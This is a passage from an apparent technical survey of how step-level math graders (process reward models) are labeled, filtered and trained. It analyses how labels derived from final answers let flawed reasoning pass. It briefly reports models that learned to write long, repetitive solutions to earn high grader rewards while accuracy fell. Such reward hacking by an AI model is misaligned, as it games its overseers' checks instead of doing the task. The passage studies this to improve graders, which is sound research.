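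By the same formula, a stronger model should have fewer flawed right answers on the same problems, because more of its solutions are sound. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on difficulty. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems on which every right answer from their small model had been flawed. The models' flaw rates differed, with human annotators finding flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems because of how the set was chosen, and o4-mini's terse solutions were hard to assess.

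The judge's strictness matters at least as much. Mang and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on problems from MATH-500, and it flagged 94 of 316 right-answer solutions (30%), whereas it flagged almost none in the other study on problems from the same benchmark. Mang and colleagues had prompted it to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors, and had given it their list of six types of flaw. Their human annotators found flaws in only 44 of the 316 solutions, all of which Gemini had also flagged, so more than half of its flags were false alarms by the human standard.

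Even the human rate of 14% is well above "extremely low". The remaining gap could come from the small models Mang and colleagues used, or from a more lenient standard in the other study. Experts also don't fully agree on what counts as a flaw. On Omni-MATH, the first three ProcessBench annotators all agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up labeled error-free, but on only 48% of those labeled flawed.

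### What this means for filtering

At ProcessBench's rates, a grader that catches half of the flawed right answers would have as many false alarms as true catches at a false-alarm rate of 1.8% on GSM8K and 54% on Omni-MATH. If it raised false alarms as often as the 7-billion-parameter grader from Zhang and colleagues, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the vetoes that a filter discards on GSM8K and about a quarter on Omni-MATH.

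The loss would also be hard to notice on easy problems. A grader that approves every solution with a right answer would judge 96.5% of those solutions correctly on GSM8K, but only 48.2% on Omni-MATH. On GSM8K, losing all ability to catch flawed reasoning in these solutions would therefore lower a grader's accuracy on them by at most 3.5 points. A developer who tests mostly on easy problems could make a grader much worse on hard ones and see almost no change in its average score.

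Tasks with few possible answers carry a similar risk even when they are easy. If a developer keeps a judge's critique whenever the judge picked the preferred response, the rates from Wang and colleagues imply that between a quarter and nearly half of the kept critiques are flawed. Wang and colleagues note that developers of math models often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open-ended ones. Developers can't do that with a comparison between two responses, or with a step grader's overall verdict, which can only be "sound" or "flawed".

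## What does a step grader learn when its labels are computed from final answers?

Monte Carlo labeling produces step labels from final answers, while filtering by verdict uses final answers to decide which existing labels stay in the training data. Monte Carlo labeling is therefore an extreme case of final answers influencing the training labels, and developers have tested it much more thoroughly than filtering.

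### How a wrong step gets a good label

For *Math-Shepherd*, two models each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem. A third model, called the completer, then finished each solution eight times from every step. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 solutions with labeled steps.

Suppose Ben buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7, which leaves him with 29. A solution begins with "3 × 12 = 38", which is wrong. Five of the eight completions subtract 7 from 38 and end with 31. The other three correct the product to 36 and end with 29. The soft label for the step is 3/8. The hard label is 1 because at least one completion reaches the correct answer, so a grader trained on hard labels learns that "3 × 12 = 38" is a good step.

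A better completer makes a wrong step's label less accurate because it corrects the mistake more often. If it does so in seven of eight completions, the soft label rises to 7/8, although the step is still wrong. Sampling more completions also makes a wrong step more likely to get a hard label of 1. If 10% of completions from the step reach the correct answer, this happens 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. *Math-Shepherd* reports a manual check of 160 GSM8K steps, in which hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

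Sound steps can be mislabeled too. On a problem that the completer solves only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions from a sound first step will fail.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found both kinds of mistake. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. With a strong completer, labels that put it too late came mostly from problems the completer usually solved, presumably because it could repair the error. On the harder problems of PRM800K, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard (binary) labels were only 61% to 67% accurate, depending on the completer. Moving from a 7-billion-parameter completer to a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

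Some recent work treats the problem as one of small samples. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains on the count of successes instead of treating the observed fraction as exact. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats steps as unreliable if their positive labels came from only a few successes. But it defines a reliable step as one from which a single completion is likely enough to succeed, and by that standard Ann's first step is very reliable. These methods better estimate the chance of success, but they don't estimate whether the step is valid.

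### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter graders on three sets of labels to measure how much the source of the labels matters. Two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one labeled using Monte Carlo completions and the other by a 72-billion-parameter judge. The third set consisted of human labels from PRM800K, which contains different solutions.

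| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels did best on ProcessBench with less than a third of the data, but the ranking reversed on Best-of-8. Best-of-8 counts only right answers, which Monte Carlo labels train a grader to predict, and a strict step grader can score lower on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on the ProcessBench solutions that reach right answers through flawed steps, and the ranking was again the reverse of the Best-of-8 ranking. In a related comparison, a grader trained on human labels found 38.2% of those flaws, and one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found 3.8%.

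The reversal is small, since only one point separates the three graders on Best-of-8. All three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%). A grader trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both tests, so a grader that is worse at finding errors isn't necessarily better at picking answers.

The way a grader combines its step scores also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them in the main comparison. Graders trained on Monte Carlo labels picked right answers more often when the team used only the last step's score, while the other graders did better with the product or the minimum. We would expect this of a value model, because nothing is left to predict at the end of a solution. A perfect value model's last score therefore equals A and contains no independent information.

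Its earlier scores can have some. If a solution reaches the right answer through a step from which most attempts fail, it was probably lucky, and a low score at that step could expose it. Unfortunately, sound solutions to hard problems also get low scores early on, because most attempts at those problems fail. This may be why the Monte Carlo grader accepted only 41.3% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, while the judge-trained one accepted 97.1%. (The grader trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data went the other way. It accepted 93.8% of them and found only 7.4% of the errors, so Monte Carlo labels don't always make a grader pessimistic.)

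When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight completions to succeed before they called a step correct, performance fell on both tests. A stricter threshold catches more slips like Ben's, but it also marks more sound steps on hard problems as wrong.

### Why does the lowest score fall on the last step?

When a grader ranks solutions by their lowest step score, the position of that score matters. In four open graders, Zhang and colleagues found the lowest score on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell at random, it would be on the last step of a ten-step solution 10% of the time. They concluded that these graders had shifted from assessing the process to assessing the outcome.

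Another possibility is that errors are easiest to see at the end. A solution that goes subtly wrong at step 3 may reach an obviously wrong answer at step 10, and a grader that does check steps could still give its lowest score to step 10. But the team's own two graders scored the same solutions and put the lowest score on the last step much less often, so the difference must come partly from the graders.

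Even so, the finding doesn't show that the four graders ignore the steps until the answer appears. A good value model would usually give a wrong solution some chance of recovery until the end, so the score would reach 0 only at the last step. In a right solution, the last score would be the highest. The lowest score should therefore fall on the last step about as often as the answer is wrong. Judging by the accuracy of majority voting, that is perhaps a third of the time for these solutions, so a figure somewhat above 40% isn't far from what a value model would produce. The grader from Jia and colleagues that gave almost no sign of an error before the last step was a more extreme case.

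Counting right and wrong answers separately would help distinguish these explanations. A value model should rarely give its lowest score to the last step of a solution that reaches the right answer. For wrong answers with a known early error, it would be useful to compare how far the score drops at the error and at the end.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model on ProcessBench by giving it each partial solution separately. Its F1 was 38.9, compared with 40.1 for the 7-billion-parameter grader trained on Monte Carlo labels. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, but the model trained to score whole solutions located errors almost as well as the one trained on 860,000 solutions with step labels.

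### Step scores without step labels

If Monte Carlo labels mostly restate final answers, a developer might as well train on the answers directly. The simplest way is to copy the final-answer label onto every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists FreePRM, which makes step labels from whether the final answer is correct. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to get step scores from a model trained without step labels.

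They start with a language model and train a copy of it to make right-answer solutions more likely and wrong-answer solutions less likely. If P(y) is the probability that the trained copy gives to a solution y, and P₀(y) is the original model's, the reward for the whole solution is

r(y) = β log [P(y) / P₀(y)]

where β is a constant that sets the scale. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits into one term per step:

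rₜ = β log [P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P₀(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

This is the implicit process reward for step t, which is positive if training made the step more likely. Suppose the original model gives Ann's first step a probability of 0.20 and the trained copy gives it 0.30. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the reward is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02. The probability would rise because solutions that begin this way usually end at 7, and nothing in the training penalizes the faulty reasoning.

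Yuan and colleagues proved that the rewards up to step t add up to a kind of value:

r₁ + … + rₜ = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

The average, E, runs over all the ways the original model might finish the solution from step t. The proof is short. The ratio P/P₀ for a finished solution is the ratio for the steps so far times the ratio for the rest, and the ratio for the rest averages to exactly 1 over the original model's endings. With a very large β, the formula gives the average reward of those endings, which is what soft labels estimate. As β approaches 0, it gives the reward of the best ending, as hard labels do. The implicit reward for a step is therefore a change in estimated value. (The estimate concerns the trained model's own reward r(y), so it is only as good as that model's judgment of final answers.)

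Yuan and colleagues trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested with Best-of-N on MATH-500. Their best version averaged 50.4%, against 47.8% for a grader they trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions, which took at least 40 times as much computation. They then trained the best version further on the Monte Carlo step labels. Its average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. (These are the averages of the nine results in their table. The averages they print for this comparison are about a point lower, but they also show no gain.)

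The labels may have added nothing because they came from the same final answers that the model had already learned from. But Yuan and colleagues pointed out that the labels were noisy and that their training method might not have been the best one for using them. The Best-of-N average was also a poor test of whether the labels added information, because labels that made the grader better at spotting right answers with flawed reasoning could have left the average unchanged or even lowered it. Yuan and colleagues didn't try adding human labels, which would have shown whether the method can use step labels at all.

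Zhang and colleagues reported that the two open graders built this way, the EurusPRM models, had an average F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench. One reason for the low score may be that a valid step can lower the chance of success, for example by starting a long calculation that the model often gets wrong. An implicit reward would penalize that step even though it contains no mistake.

### Repairing the labels

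*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* tries to remove the kind of error in Ben's example. A language model checks whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step under review, and any completion that does counts as a failure for that step. The three completions that recomputed 36 would no longer count in favor of "3 × 12 = 38", and both of that step's labels would fall to 0. In the paper's tests, this raised a grader's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

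In a further stage, the grader scores its own training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training continues. After three rounds, the F1 reached 57.4. This is nearly the opposite of agreement filtering, because the method keeps the disputed cases and uses the grader's scores as their labels.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. One step in a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The grader trained on uncorrected Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, while the final grader gave it 35.8.

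This repair works only if the completer detects the mistake and states it. Most completions of Ann's solution don't need to revisit her first step, so they will still count as honest successes.

Ding and colleagues use only the completer's own success rate. They divide the fraction of successful completions from a step by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time and 30% of completions from a step succeed, the label is 0.75 instead of 0.3. This keeps steps from getting low labels just because the problem is hard. They apply this adjustment only to steps at or shortly before the apparent first error, where Monte Carlo labels most often misplace the error. They treat earlier steps as correct.

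They don't check the individual steps of right-answer solutions. If the model usually solves the problem, they label every step of a right-answer solution correct. Checking a ten-step solution would take 80 completions, and they found that few such solutions contain errors when the model is strong on the problem. Skipping the check may be a sensible way to use compute, but it has the same effect on the labels as a verdict filter.

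The abstract of *SCAN* reports a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the base model's score when prompted to act as a judge, so the difference isn't a gain over ordinary Monte Carlo training. The final score is still impressive for a grader trained on labels from small models, and it is slightly higher than that of the grader trained on PRM800K. But the graders fail in different ways, which the average scores don't show. The last two columns of the table cover only OlympiadBench.

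| Training labels | Average F1, all four sources | First errors found | Error-free solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from Zhang and colleagues | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Monte Carlo, repaired by Ding and colleagues | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Monte Carlo, with reflection check and relabeling | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

Both repairs find at least as many errors as the human-trained grader, but they reject far more sound solutions. This would happen if a grader still confused a hard problem with a bad step, though a different threshold for accepting steps could also explain part of the difference.

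Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, by contrast, tie the step scores to the final answer on purpose. Their method, conditional reward modeling, defines a "wrong state" as a point from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The grader estimates h(t), the chance that step t enters a wrong state if no earlier step did. Multiplying 1 − h(t) over all the steps gives the estimated chance of a right answer. For three steps with h = 0.1, 0.5 and 0, that chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 45%. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of a right answer.

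By this definition, a solution with a right answer never enters a wrong state, whatever its reasoning, so the grader is trained to treat every step Ann wrote as correct. The method works well for getting right answers. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 64.1% on MATH-500 when the method guided its search with 100 samples, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary step grader trained on the same data. In reinforcement learning without an answer key, models trained against the ordinary grader learned to write long, repetitive solutions that earned high rewards while their accuracy fell, but models trained with conditional rewards did not.

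Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed the position of the first error in each wrong-answer solution from a grader's training, leaving only final-answer labels. Accuracy at picking the best of 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Restoring the positions for 10% of the solutions raised it to 47.6%. The positions came from Monte Carlo labels, so those labels do contain information that a final answer alone doesn't, at least about wrong-answer solutions.

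### When value is the right target

These are objections to Monte Carlo labels only if the aim is to check reasoning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards are meant to help a model reach right answers, and that judging each step's correctness may be a poor way to do that. A model exploring a hard problem might need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution.

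A step can be valid without being useful, as in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is valid, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24. In Yu and colleagues' data, labels for whether a step was valid matched labels for whether it was both valid and helpful only 56.9% of the time in this game, compared with 98.6% on GSM8K. In the Game of 24, a grader trained on validity alone failed to guide the search, while a value model raised the share of right answers among the sampled solutions from about 10% to about 80%. On GSM8K, the two did equally well.

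Setlur and colleagues, however, recommend rewarding the change in value that a step produces, which they call progress, rather than the raw value. Suppose a search can keep only some of its partial solutions. One has a high chance of success, and its next step lowers that chance by 5 points. Another has a low chance, and its next step raises it by 20. Ranking by value can keep the first and drop the second, even though the second solution's step was better.

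They also argue that progress should be measured with a separate model, the prover. If the prover is too strong, it succeeds from almost any step, so its chance of success barely changes from one step to the next, much as a strong completer hid Ben's slip. If it is too weak, it fails from every step, and the change is again near zero. A prover somewhat weaker than the model being trained can work well. In their experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than picking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded progress needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards alone.

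These are good reasons to train a value model when the goal is a right answer and someone can check it, but they don't make the model's score a test of whether a step is sound. A developer can also score soundness and value separately. *DuaShepherd* (2025) trains one model with two outputs, one for whether a step is correct and one for its potential to lead to the right answer. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the combination works better than the value estimate alone.

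## Does it matter what the grader is required to agree with?

A filter that compares overall verdicts with final answers discards every case where the grader found a flaw in a solution with a right answer. Developers of step graders often require agreement on individual steps instead. Whether this keeps those cases depends on where the step judgments used for comparison come from. A person who reads Ann's solution can confirm that her first step is wrong, but no one can confirm that from eight completions that all end at 7.

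### A judge and Monte Carlo labels

Zhang and colleagues used a filter that kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. It relied on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model that checked each solution and stopped at the first error it found, and on hard Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step.

When a judge catches a flaw behind a right answer, as with Ann's solution, the Monte Carlo labels will usually differ from the judge's flag, and the filter will drop the case. The flag survives only if all eight completions from the flawed step fail, which should be rare because the solution got from that step to the right answer. Suppose the chance of recovering from a flawed step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the model that wrote the solution recovers as often as the completer. (Zhang and colleagues used writers and completers of the same size from closely related model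 families.) All eight completions then fail 20% of the time if the solution ended in a wrong answer, but only 2.2% of the time if it ended in a right one. This makes the Monte Carlo labels about one-ninth as likely to match the judge's flag when the answer is right.

Flaws that the judge misses usually stay in the data with every step marked correct, and there are probably many of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same judge on ProcessBench, it found the first error in 62.8% of the flawed solutions from GSM8K but only 36.6% of those from Omni-MATH. So among solutions with right answers, the kept data should contain few flaws that are accurately labeled and a fair number that the judge marked correct. This is an inference from the filter's rule, not a count of what the filter kept.

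The rule also drops too many solutions with wrong answers, because Monte Carlo labels often place the error slightly late, as Ding and colleagues found. If the judge places the error at step 3 and the Monte Carlo labels place it at step 4, the filter drops the solution even though both detected the mistake.

A filter can also work one step at a time. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had a judge check steps that already had Monte Carlo labels. They kept the judge's assessment only if it found no fault in a step labeled positive, or at least one fault in a step labeled negative. Under this rule, an accurate flag on Ann's first step would be discarded. Adding about 55,000 solutions filtered this way to 345,000 from PRM800K still raised their grader's average F1 on ProcessBench from 65.2 to 69.5. That gain may well have come from other kinds of error,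 since F1 doesn't separately measure how well the grader catches right answers reached for wrong reasons.

### The filtered graders still catch these flaws

If training on such data turned a step grader into an answer predictor, the grader should do badly on flawed solutions with right answers. Zhang and colleagues' graders, which were trained on filtered data, did better on these solutions than any other open grader tested. Averaged over the four sources in ProcessBench, their 72-billion-parameter grader found 58.1% of the errors and their 7-billion-parameter grader found 53.9%. The grader trained on human labels found 38.2%, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found 3.8%.

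The average understates the larger grader's lead, because it gives the seven GSM8K cases the same weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The larger grader found only two of those seven. Over all 521 cases, it found 66% of the errors and the smaller filtered grader found 56%.

Zhang and colleagues also report how often each grader found the first error across all flawed solutions. Subtracting the right-answer cases gives each grader's success rate on flawed solutions with wrong answers. This assumes that the researchers scored both sets the same way. The table leaves out GSM8K because seven cases are too few to compare.

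| Grader | MATH: right answer | MATH: wrong answer | OlympiadBench: right answer | OlympiadBench: wrong answer | Omni-MATH: right answer | Omni-MATH: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, 7B | 68.1% | 68.0% | 48.4% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Filtered, 72B | 76.6% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 69.6% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| Human labels, 7B | 50.0% | 47.6% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 28.2% | 30.6% |
| *Math-Shepherd* labels, 7B | 9.6% | 20.6% | 4.3% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 5.4% |

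The filtered graders found errors about as often in solutions with right answers as in those with wrong ones, except on OlympiadBench, where they did somewhat worse. The grader trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found errors two to five times as often when the answer was wrong. A grader that relies heavily on the answer would be expected to show this pattern, although this one was poor at finding errors of any kind.

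The filtered 7B grader accepted 85.5% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions and the human-trained grader accepted 87.3%, so the filtered grader wasn't simply stricter.

### Why the filter may not deserve the credit

These results are strong evidence that requiring a grader to agree with labels computed from final answers doesn't necessarily destroy its ability to check steps. They don't show that the filter is harmless, because the graders differ in much more than their filters.

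The graders differ in the amount of training data, which Ding and colleagues list as 1.5 million samples for the filtered 7B grader and 264,000 for the human-trained one. Qwen models wrote the solutions in the filtered data and many of the test solutions in ProcessBench, whereas an OpenAI model wrote the solutions in PRM800K. The filtered grader also learned from labels that a 72-billion-parameter judge had confirmed. All the graders in the table started from models that were already good at mathematics, so they may have been able to recognize many mistakes before this training.

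A controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the filter accounts for little of the lead. On the same 860,000 solutions, a grader trained on all the judge's labels did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained only on the 40% where the Monte Carlo labels agreed. The grader trained on all the labels had an average F1 of 46.5, while the 7B grader the team later released scored 73.5. The released grader's data went through the same kind of filter, but filtering made little difference in the comparison, so something else must explain most of that gap.

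Requiring agreement on the error's location also doesn't stop final answers from influencing the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained graders on hard and soft Monte Carlo labels, using a larger set that the filter cut from 3 million to 1.5 million samples. The two kinds of label performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels did much better afterwards. A sound step on a difficult problem keeps its low soft label even after the judge agrees that it contains no error.

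The evidence doesn't include a grader trained on the same solutions, with the same judge, but filtered by verdict. Comparing it with the existing grader on the 521 right-answer cases would show how much the choice of filter matters.

### Human step labels against final answers

Khalifa and colleagues came closer to that experiment. They prompted a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. One filter kept the 65,000 critiques whose judgment of every step matched the human label. The other kept the 128,000 critiques whose judgment of the last step matched the correctness of the final answer. They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set.

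The critic was prompted to stop at the first wrong step, so a flag was normally its last judgment. The second rule should therefore behave much like a verdict filter in practice.

The filters differ most visibly when the final answer is wrong. Suppose the first real error is in step 6, but the critic marks step 2, which is correct, as an error and stops. The answer-based filter keeps the critique because the final answer is wrong. The filter based on human labels drops it because the labels mark step 2 as correct.

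Khalifa and colleagues tested the two graders by using them to guide a beam search on 100 problems from MATH-500. In this kind of search, a model proposes several possible next steps, the grader scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. The most common final answer among the surviving solutions counts as the result. The grader trained on answer-filtered critiques was "substantially worse", even with nearly twice as much data. (With 100 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of around 4 or 5 points, so the test could only reveal a fairly large gap.)

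This is good evidence that matching final answers is a poor way to choose critiques, but weaker evidence that the resulting grader stopped checking steps. Like Best-of-N, the search tests only final answers. PRM800K also contains few right answers reached through flawed steps, so most of the damage probably came from critiques that marked the wrong step as the error in a solution with a wrong answer.

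Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious critiques may get through even when they must match every human label, because the labels don't show whether a critic that correctly rejected a step had a good reason for doing so.

Training on filtered critiques can also raise a grader's scores without improving its judgment. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to give a usable verdict on 51.4% of the OlympiadBench cases, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. After training on just 1,000 filtered critiques, that fell to 1.4% and its F1 rose from 5.0 to 76.3, so much of the gain must have come from learning to finish a critique in the required format.

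### When the verdict comes from reading the steps

Critiques can be filtered for agreement with one another instead of with an answer key. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one language model check each solution 16 times without access to the reference answer. They tried two ways of choosing one of the 16 critiques for training. The first took the majority verdict on whether the whole solution was correct and picked a critique at random from those that agreed with it. The second took the majority verdict on each step and picked a critique that matched the majority on every step.

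They trained 14-billion-parameter graders on about 63,000 critiques chosen by each method. The table gives the graders' average F1 on ProcessBench. One type of grader only labels the steps, while the other also explains each judgment.

| How the developers obtained the critique | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Single critique, without the reference answer | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique by a model that saw the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
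| Majority vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on steps instead of verdicts gained less than one point. That's a much smaller effect than Khalifa and colleagues' description of their result suggests, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. The difference makes sense if the source of the verdict matters more than the level of detail. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a majority can reject Ann's solution even though her answer is right, and a critique that rejects it can then enter the training data.

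Voting on steps can miss a flaw that voting on verdicts would catch. Suppose six of the 16 critiques mark Ann's first step as wrong, four mark her second as wrong because it builds on the first, and six mark no errors. The overall vote is 10 to 6 against the solution, so the training critique will be one that rejects it. But no step has a majority against it, so a vote on each step would approve the whole solution.

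Rahman and colleagues attribute the weaker results with the reference answer to anchoring. They say a model that knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. This would have much the same effect as an answer-based filter, but it would happen during the judge's own grading. Still, seeing the answer raised the average F1 by 2.5 to 3.4 points over a single critique without it. The answer apparently helped the model find more errors overall, but the average doesn't show whether the model missed more flawed steps in solutions with right answers.

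As a further check, Rahman and colleagues labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The step-by-step vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single critique.

### Catching mistakes that lower the odds

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the hard Monte Carlo label with a relative one. They divided the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labeled the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8.

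In the problem about Ben's pencils, suppose the completer succeeds 90% of the time from the start, but in three of eight attempts after the step "3 × 12 = 38". The ratio is 0.375 / 0.9, or about 0.42, so the relative label marks the step as wrong, while the hard label marks it as correct. If a solution makes this mistake but still reaches the right answer, the relative label can agree with a judge that flags the step.

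It still can't confirm the flag on Ann's first step, because her mistake hardly changes the chance of reaching 7. It can also mislabel valid steps. If a sound but difficult approach lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, the ratio is 0.67 and the label is "wrong".

Zhao and colleagues paired these labels with a judge, QwQ-32B, that writes an analysis of each step and then writes and runs code to check it. Running the code for 3 × 12 gives 36, whatever answer the solution reaches. They discarded the whole solution if the relative label and the judge disagreed on any step, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

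In an agreement filter like this, both sources give the same labels to every case that survives. Changing the Monte Carlo rule therefore changes only which cases the grader learns from. Zhao and colleagues compared several rules. If they reran the filter each time, the results show how much that selection matters:

| Monte Carlo rule for a correct step | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| At least one completion succeeds | 73.2 |
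| Success rate after the step is at least 0.1 times the rate before | 73.5 |
| At least 0.5 times the rate before | 73.5 |
| At least 0.8 times the rate before | 75.2 |
| At least equal to the rate before | 72.3 |

The range is only about three points. Training on the written analyses and code made a much larger difference. A grader trained on only the labels from the same 23,000 examples scored 60.0, about 15 points below the best result in the table. Unlike a label, an analysis shows how to check a step, and the grader may be able to use the same method on flaws that the filter removed from its training data. That would help explain why the choice of cases mattered so little for the average F1.

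### Two sources with the same blind spot

A filter can require agreement between two sources that both depend on final answers. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed Monte Carlo labels with a weak completer and a strong one, then kept only the steps where the two labels agreed.

In one of their examples, two perfect squares differ by 133, and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from this error and ends with a fraction. The strong completer corrects the factors to 19 and 7 and reaches the right answer, 205. Since the completers disagree about the step, the filter drops it.

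Filtering for agreement between a weak and a strong completer keeps a step labeled as an error only if even the strong completer can't recover from it, and a step labeled correct only if even the weak one can finish from it. In a test on solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong completer's were 83.4%, but the labels on which they agreed were 94.1% accurate.

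The gain depends on the two completers making different mistakes. If their errors were statistically independent, labels on which they agreed should be about 95% accurate:

0.782 × 0.834 / (0.782 × 0.834 + 0.218 × 0.166) ≈ 0.947

That's very close to what Wang and colleagues found. But when they paired two strong completers, the accuracy was only 85.6%, while the same calculation predicts about 96%. Two strong models tend to reach the right answer despite the same flawed steps, so their agreement adds little information.

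Ann's first step exposes an error that weak and strong completers share. Both will reach 7 from it, so the filter will keep the step as correct. The 94.1% figure is weak evidence about such cases because PRM800K contains few of them.

Filtering improved the trained grader modestly. Best-of-8 accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, was 74.1% with 5,000 filtered examples and 73.1% with 5,000 random ones. On VisualProcessBench, a separate benchmark for judging individual steps, the final grader scored 65.9, against 62.0 for an earlier grader of similar size. But Wang and colleagues didn't report a score on that benchmark for a version trained without the filter, and they had first trained the final grader on a much larger dataset to predict answer correctness.

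Better completers make this kind of filter less useful. When Wang and colleagues used a reasoning model as the strong completer, it labeled more than 98% of steps as correct, because it usually recovered from earlier mistakes. An agreement filter could then keep error labels on at most 2% of the steps, however many errors the solutions contained.

### The filters compared

The entries about lost flaws behind right answers follow from the rules, not from counts of the discarded cases.

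| Filter | What must match | What the filter discards | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A judge and hard Monte Carlo labels, on the first error | About 60% of 860,000 solutions, probably including most flaws the judge caught behind right answers | Released graders found 53.9% (7B) and 58.1% (72B) of flaws behind right answers |
| Pala and colleagues | A judge and the Monte Carlo label, on each step | Any flaw the judge finds in a step with a positive label | Average F1 rose from 65.2 to 69.5 when they added the filtered data |
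| Khalifa and colleagues, by step | A critique and human labels, on every step | Critiques that misjudge any step | Better beam search with 65,000 critiques |
| Khalifa and colleagues, by answer | The critique's last judgment and the final answer | Nearly all flags on solutions with right answers | Substantially worse beam search with 128,000 critiques |
| Rahman and colleagues, by verdict | A critique and the majority of 16, on the whole solution | Critiques with the minority verdict | F1 of 66.6, or 65.0 with explanations |
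| Rahman and colleagues, by step | A critique and the majority of 16, on every step | Critiques that differ from the majority on any step | F1 of 67.5, or 65.7 with explanations |
| Zhao and colleagues | A judge that runs code and relative Monte Carlo labels, on every step | About 51% of the data, including flaws that barely lower the chance of success | F1 of 75.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Weak and strong completers, on each step | Errors that only the strong completer can repair, and sound steps that only it can finish from | Labels 94.1% accurate; Best-of-8 one point above random selection |

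## Can a grader rewarded only for its final verdict still learn to check steps?

Reinforcement learning can train a grader without step labels. The grader reads a solution, writes out a check of each step and ends with a verdict. A program compares the verdict with the correctness of the final answer, and training makes checks with matching verdicts more likely. One grader trained this way outscored every trained grader that its developers compared it with on ProcessBench. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding agreement with final answers always turns step graders into answer predictors, because the effect should be clearest in graders trained this way.

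### What the reward does to a correct objection

Most of this work trains the grader with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The grader writes several reviews of the same solution, and each review gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the answer check and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes reviews that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. How strongly it does so depends on the review's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the average.

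Suppose a grader writes eight checks of Ann's solution.

| What the check does | Number of checks | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both steps, verdict "correct" | 5 | 1 | +0.25 |
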